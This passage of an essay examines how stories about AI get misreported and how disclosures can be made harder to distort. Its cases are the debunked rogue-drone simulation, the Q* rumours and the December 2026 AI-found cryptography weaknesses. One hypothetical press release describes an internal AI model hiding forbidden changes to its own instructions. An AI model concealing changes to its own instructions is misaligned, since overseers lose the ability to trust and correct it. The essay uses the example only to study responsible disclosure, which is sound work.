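Journalists added references to *The Terminator*, but the main error was already in the official conference report, so even a reporter who copied it carefully would have got the story wrong. Calling the Air Force before publishing would have helped.

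The correction came quickly but didn't reach every copy of the story. PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all* has a new headline, but its web address still contains the old claim. The War Zone added an update to its article. Three years later, a June 2026 copy of Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* still described the test as real.

### Q*, 2023

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that staff had sent the board a letter warning that a discovery could threaten humanity. Its sources were two unnamed people, and Reuters had not seen the letter. When Reuters asked OpenAI for comment, the company acknowledged a project called Q* in an email to its staff, according to Fortune (2023). Q* could reportedly solve simple mathematical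 problems.

Reuters soon softened its story. The article's web address still says that the letter "precipitated" Altman's dismissal, but the later headline says only that the warning came before it. Reuters also changed the text to say that the researchers "wrote" the letter rather than "sent" it. Other outlets had already made stronger claims. Android Authority's *OpenAI reportedly made a potentially scary AI breakthrough* (2023) said the letter was believed to be the "tipping point" for the dismissal.

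A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* noted. Readers had to choose between anonymous sources. Altman could have cleared up some of the confusion, but told The Verge a week later that he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". In March 2024, when far fewer people were paying attention, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which found that worries about safety or the pace of development hadn't caused Altman's dismissal. OpenAI had hired the firm and didn't publish the full review.

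The rumour was partly right about the technology. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and in September the company released o1, a model that was much better at mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The 2023 story therefore contained early news of an important advance, but a reader who believed all of it would have expected an imminent threat to humanity from a system that could do school mathematics.

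### When institutions mislead the public

Officials and companies also start false stories. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor and police chief of New Orleans made alarming statements about violence in the city. News media relied on these statements to report rapes and killings as fact, but the statements later turned out to be unsubstantiated. DiFonzo and Bordia use the case to show that people can pass on a rumour as established fact.

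Institutions can also offer false reassurance. After the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, the army announced that an ammunition store had exploded and nobody was hurt. That September, General Groves brought reporters to the test site to counter accurate Japanese reports that radiation was killing survivors of the bombings.

False reassurance about an internal AI model would be harder to expose than hype about a product, because an internal model has no customers to notice the problem. Literally true statements can also mislead. For example, Anthropic's public wording about its research speed was less informative than its private estimate. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, but the ban can't ensure that every summary is good.

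Fine and colleagues say that rumours are most likely to appear before a crisis if people distrust the government or remember that it handled an earlier crisis badly. An official who calms people with a false statement may therefore make the next true statement less effective.

### Does misreporting justify secrecy?

The head of a sensitive project could use these stories to argue for staying silent. Facebook published its research, and people retold it as a story about engineers fighting a dangerous machine. If a company announced that its own AI model did most of its research, the headlines might be worse. The public could panic, and a rival that believed the headlines might drop its precautions.

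The argument has some merit, because a well-kept secret produces no rumours. The three stories above are also a biased sample, since nobody can write about secrets that never got out.

But silence often fails. Suppose that if the invented company discloses what its model can do, there is a 50% chance that most people will hear a badly exaggerated version. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the story leaks, and 80% of leaked stories are badly exaggerated. The results are:

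| | Most people hear a badly exaggerated version | Most people hear a roughly accurate version | Most people hear nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Silence | 24% | 6% | 70% |

With these numbers, silence halves the chance of a false story but also nearly eliminates the chance that people learn the truth. A company that counts only false headlines will choose silence. Legislators who have to regulate the model would probably prefer a 50% chance of good information, especially if they can read the company's statement themselves.

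False stories are also easier to correct once the work has been disclosed. Reporters could check the chatbot story against the paper. But OpenAI couldn't easily deny the false parts of the Q* rumours without discussing the true ones, so the uncertainty lasted for months.

Companies and governments worried about misreporting can reasonably take a few days to check a surprising result and write a clear explanation. But that worry is a bad reason to withhold policy information indefinitely, because journalists can misreport almost anything, and a company could use the same excuse to hide any embarrassing fact.

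The claim that early, specific and checkable statements reduce misreporting has modest support. Andrews, Fichet and colleagues found in *Keeping Up with the Tweet-dashians* that official accounts can help slow a rumour on Twitter by denying it. Fine and colleagues cite research in which early, forceful official denials were the most likely to stop a rumour. But they warn that a response can draw more attention to the rumour, and that denials can fail when people distrust the government. A trial of better press releases changed headlines only slightly. None of this research tested AI announcements.

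### How to make a disclosure harder to distort

The strongest evidence is for writing the press release carefully. If the invented company announces that its model hid forbidden changes to its own instructions, the headline should state the scale of the problem, as in "Internal AI model hid changes in under 1% of long runs". Adams and colleagues found that most of the improvement in news headlines came from releases for which they had suggested both careful claims and an explicit caveat, so the company should include both. The caveat could be that the runs it checked may not be typical.

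The company should also say whether the events happened in real work, in a test or in a thought experiment. One clear sentence would probably have prevented most of the drone story. The company should name someone who can answer questions and link to a document that reporters can check, since Oh and colleagues found that missing sources were the main cause of rumours. If it can't answer an obvious question, it can say so and give a date for the next update. This seems sensible after cases like General Motors, but the studies here didn't test it.

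A company doesn't have to answer every rumour. Fine and colleagues recommend watching small ones before responding. Once a rumour has spread widely, the company should confirm the true parts as well as deny the false ones. In November 2023, OpenAI could have confirmed that Q* existed and could solve simple mathematical problems, and said whether the board had received a letter, without explaining how the system worked.

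Journalists can help by asking whether their source has seen the document, and by quoting someone with no stake in the product. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) also recommends investigating how AI promises work out in practice. When a story turns out to be wrong, editors should correct the headline as well as the text, and tell the outlets that copied it.

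## The encryption weaknesses announced in December 2026

It is hard to write an early and specific statement about a dangerous discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in 2026, after each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They publicly confirmed the discoveries on 5 December, three days after officials issued a warning.

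Encryption usually relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to set but very hard to solve. Two families of methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, protect most websites, payments and private messages. A large enough quantum computer could break both, but nobody has built one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards in the United States, has published "post-quantum" replacements that use different mathematics. Governments were already slowly adopting these. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that in June President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

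### A secret kept since the summer

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei doesn't name any sources.

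Reuters described the pause in more detail on 6 December, in a report that Geo News reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two unnamed sources said all three companies had stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Google's research nearly stopped in November.

### The research Anthropic did publish

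Anthropic had published a separate discovery on 30 November. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin quote the company as saying the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice.

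Before publishing, Anthropic showed the results to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the group found the attack would need more computation than known attacks. Anyone could then read both the research and the assessment. This was a good way to disclose a result, though being open is much easier when nobody can carry out the attack.

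Rumours still spread. According to Knodel, *Nature* published a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and someone then posted a cryptic link to the review group's new website, which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. People took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe, though its purpose was to give them a calm assessment.

The published research is about the new standards, not the older methods that people use now, which are the subject of the unpublished findings. Officials wanted people to switch to the new standards, but anyone who confused the two sets of results could conclude that the new standards were the weak ones and put off switching.

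### What each body disclosed

On 2 December the NSA published a notice for operators of national security systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. It said that "frontier SI companies" (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI) had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The NSA called this, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and told operators to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

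The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a calmer joint statement. In the version the NSA posted, the three agencies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. This sentence was in the middle of a long text that also praised American companies and the administration. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice to switch.

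This left it unclear whether the officials meant the lattice research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), settled the question on 3 December. He told journalists that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He said the NCSC had learned of it through classified channels, and referred them to the NSA for questions about who had made it.

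NIST (2026) posted a short statement that evening saying it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to speed up their plans.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

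| Date | Who | What they revealed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA | AI companies had reported discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and operators of sensitive systems should remove certain methods | The companies, the algorithms at risk, and whether it meant the lattice research |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | The companies were American, and there was no immediate and widespread threat | The same details, and the evidence for the reassurance |
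| 3 December | Britain's NCSC | The discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research | The algorithms, who made the discovery, and whether an attack needs a quantum computer |
| 3 December | NIST | It still trusted the post-quantum standards | The algorithms at risk, and any clear assessment of the unpublished findings |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | They had found the weaknesses separately, and would switch their own systems by mid-2027 | The algorithms, the methods, the exact dates and the pause in research |
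| 8 December | NSA, replying to news reports | It was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies | The rules it had reportedly proposed |

The NSA signed both the alarming notice and the calm statement on 2 December. The two documents had different audiences, and both could be right. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, so a military plan that has to stay secret for 20 years is already at risk if someone might break its encryption in five. The same delay would make a stolen login code useless, because the code expires in a minute. Neither document explained this difference to ordinary readers, who saw "immediately" in one and "no immediate threat" in the other.

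The British had a similar problem. On 2 December the NCSC was telling organisations that the lattice research didn't threaten post-quantum cryptography, so they should keep to its existing timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). After the American warning, the NCSC published a notice with "urgent action" in the title, but the summary still pointed readers to the NCSC's timelines.

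### What the partial disclosure did

After the warning, Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, according to the Reuters report. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. The warning was only part of the reason for these changes. A deadline for national security systems was already set for 1 January, as Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and in March Google had brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029.

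Experts immediately started trying to work out what officials had not disclosed. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods, but suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve for a while. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concluded that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

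This guess was reasonable, but the NSA might have been repeating its ordinary rules in the guidance. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the methods on the removal list were approved for national security systems anyway, and that the agency didn't say anyone had broken them.

Within days, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256, a common elliptic curve, was "broken". Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, notes that on 7 December *The New York Times* identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. None of the official statements had confirmed this.

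Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may call a method broken if an attack needs less work than its designers promised, even if nobody could do that work. Suppose, for illustration, that a method should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break and someone finds a way to do it in 2¹⁰⁰. That is about 270 million times fewer steps, but a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need roughly 40,000 years. The companies haven't disclosed how much work a real attack would take.

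Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had received a private briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he couldn't give all the details but told people to assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. A company's technical staff who read Prince, Valsorda and Joyce on the same day could have reached three different conclusions about what to do.

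Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Tsai also quotes a report that four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the currency's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses hours after the warning. The timing suggests that the owners were reacting to the news, but their reason is unconfirmed.

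The claims also became stronger as people repeated them. The three agencies had said the discoveries affected "some" cryptography, but Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, began by saying the government had claimed that AI was getting closer to cracking the encryption behind "all of modern life". Reuters reported that the NSA was considering rules for AI companies, but Wheatley wrote that it intended to impose one of them. Wheatley also wrote that the order to stop research came in the previous week, but reported in the same article that Anthropic had stopped in October.

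Research on rumour would predict much of this, since the subject was important and the evidence was ambiguous. Officials could have removed one source of confusion on 2 December by adding a sentence saying that the warning did not concern the lattice research. This would have helped defenders and given attackers very little useful information.

### Why they kept the details secret

The case for withholding the attack methods is strong. If the companies published an attack now, criminals could use it against everyone who was slow to switch to new encryption. Switching is harder than fixing a software flaw because organisations have to find every place they use the old encryption. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that some equipment has its encryption built in for its whole working life.

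Switching encryption also can't protect messages that spies have already recorded. The NSA said adversaries were collecting encrypted information to read later. These recordings make it more urgent to warn people, so they stop sending secrets with weak encryption, but they also keep the method dangerous for longer than most software attacks.

The case for hiding the names of the algorithms is weaker. Suppose a bank has 100 systems to convert, 60 that use elliptic curves and 40 that use RSA, and can convert ten a month. If it knew that only elliptic curves were at risk, it could convert all 60 of those systems in six months. If it converted systems in random order, it would convert about 36 of them in that time and leave about 24 exposed. Naming the algorithms would also tell rival code-breakers where to concentrate, but they had only two main families to choose from and could read Valsorda's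 analysis.

The companies also withheld their exact discovery dates. A month-by-month account probably wouldn't help anyone break a code, but it would show how long the public went without a warning. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, so the public might otherwise have waited longer.

### Should the research stop?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, agrees that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when defenders need time (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she distinguishes such caution from slowing down discovery itself. She argues that mathematical discoveries won't stay within one country or a few laboratories, so stopping legitimate research at home won't stop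 adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement. If Reuters' sources are right, the companies had already paused the research they were defending, so the statement may have been a polite objection.

The strength of the argument depends on how far behind the adversaries are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead. The 90-day estimate is for AI models in general, though, and nobody outside China knows how much effort Chinese laboratories put into code-breaking.

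The risk of theft is the best reason for a pause, since nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. But a pause fully protects people only if it lasts until they have switched to safer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish switching until 2027, and some federal systems have until 2035, so a pause of a few months would be too short to protect everyone fully. Defenders would also learn less during a pause about which methods are still safe. A pause might not stop all American code-breaking research either, because the NSA employs its own mathematicians.

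The NSA has reportedly proposed going further. According to Geo News, the rules under consideration would require people in the AI industry to get security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. The government can't normally classify research that a company has paid for itself, so a compulsory version might need new legal authority. Many researchers at these companies are foreign, and one source said some could lose access to their own work.

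OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested on 8 December that the ability to break encryption might belong only in government institutions and national laboratories. But Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that stopping researchers from finding weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed.

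The NSA denied that it was slowing AI and said it was working with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign espionage (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The second statement gives the agency's purpose, and could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause.

Anthropic's new policy bans customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Grubbs quotes the company as expecting the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, or fewer than 6 in 100,000. But if cryptographers account for only 10 in every 100,000 sessions, the safeguards could interrupt more than half of their sessions. Anthropic admits that the safeguards may also block the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory.

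Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that such limits would let the NSA gain the control over public research that it failed to get in earlier disputes. That may be too pessimistic, since academics can still work without AI, but he is right that engineers need to understand attacks to design good replacements for weak encryption. Limiting anonymous customers is easier to defend than stopping the companies' own research, because a customer may be a criminal. Anthropic could reduce the harm to research by giving vetted cryptographers wider access, but its new safeguards apply even to customers in its existing verification programme.

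### Who should speak for the government?

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, thinks the government should brief cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. In Soghoian (2026), *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, he explains that much of the cryptography community distrusts the NSA. The agency both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, a conflict that critics also see in the government's process for handling software flaws. Even so, the NSA had given outsiders more useful technical information than anyone else had.

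NIST is responsible for the civilian standards but said very little. Soghoian points out that the agency didn't link to its statement from its home page or news pages. The confidence NIST expressed seems to concern only the published lattice research, so a hurried reader could mistake it for reassurance about the secret findings. NIST did promise an earlier timetable for retiring older methods, which organisations can use to plan.

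Soghoian understands that the academics who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they reveal them. He worries that everyone else will rush to upgrade. A badly planned upgrade can take down important systems, and organisations had years to prepare for the last comparable one, the repair of the Y2K date bug.

Under his proposal, a briefed cryptographer could accidentally reveal too much. But the government could bar reviewers from discussing the attack and let them say only whether the official advice was sound, roughly how urgent the switch was, and whether the public summary left out anything that would change a reader's plans. The group that reviewed the lattice research had already shown that cryptographers could examine a result privately and then publish a clear verdict. Officials could have asked the same people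 to review the secret findings, or explained why that wasn't possible.

### Judging the announcement by the 1945 test

The censors of the Smyth Report could release information if it was useful and either obvious to experts or of little value to a bomb-maker. The equivalent rule for encryption would consider the information's value to a code-breaker instead.

The test doesn't settle whether to announce the discoveries at all, because it assumes that the bomb has already exploded and everyone knows it works. In December 2026, code-breakers could learn from the announcement itself that success was possible, which is the idea hazard that Bostrom described. Announcing the discoveries was still right, because organisations can't protect themselves against a danger they don't know about, and because two companies had found weaknesses separately, which made it more likely that others would too.

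Once the existence of the weaknesses was public, disclosing most of the other official facts easily passed the test. Organisations needed to know, for example, that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, and knowing this doesn't help anyone break the older methods.

The attack methods fail this test because, although they would interest scientists, they aren't obvious and would be very valuable to a code-breaker. The 1945 allowance for anything a college laboratory could discover within a year doesn't yet apply if the discovery required a frontier model that only its developer can use. It could apply quite soon, as public models improve, so the companies should review this decision every few months.

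The names of the algorithms are a close case. The May 1945 wording allowed censors to release information that experts could deduce or guess, and experts were guessing the names within a day. The stricter July wording required censors to be sure that experts would deduce the information. Officials who followed the May wording would have published the names by the end of the week.

The proposed NSA rules and the pause easily pass the test. Citizens need to know whether an intelligence agency is deciding what private researchers may study, and knowing this wouldn't help a foreign government break a code. Officials could have withheld the technical list of forbidden experiments and published the rest. Instead, the public learned about the rules from two anonymous people, much as it had learned about the White House's framework for frontier models.

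### What outsiders still don't know

By 8 December neither the companies nor the government had named the algorithms or said how much an attack would cost. The companies found weaknesses separately, but they haven't said whether they found the same ones. Outsiders can't tell whether the findings would let someone read messages, forge digital signatures, or both.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The companies say these have always existed, so someone else could have found them years ago. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is some evidence against this, but a code-breaking agency that had known for years would have good reason to keep quiet. If it did know, people relied on weak encryption while their own government could have warned them. Only people with access to classified information can answer the question, and nobody has set a date for telling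 the public.
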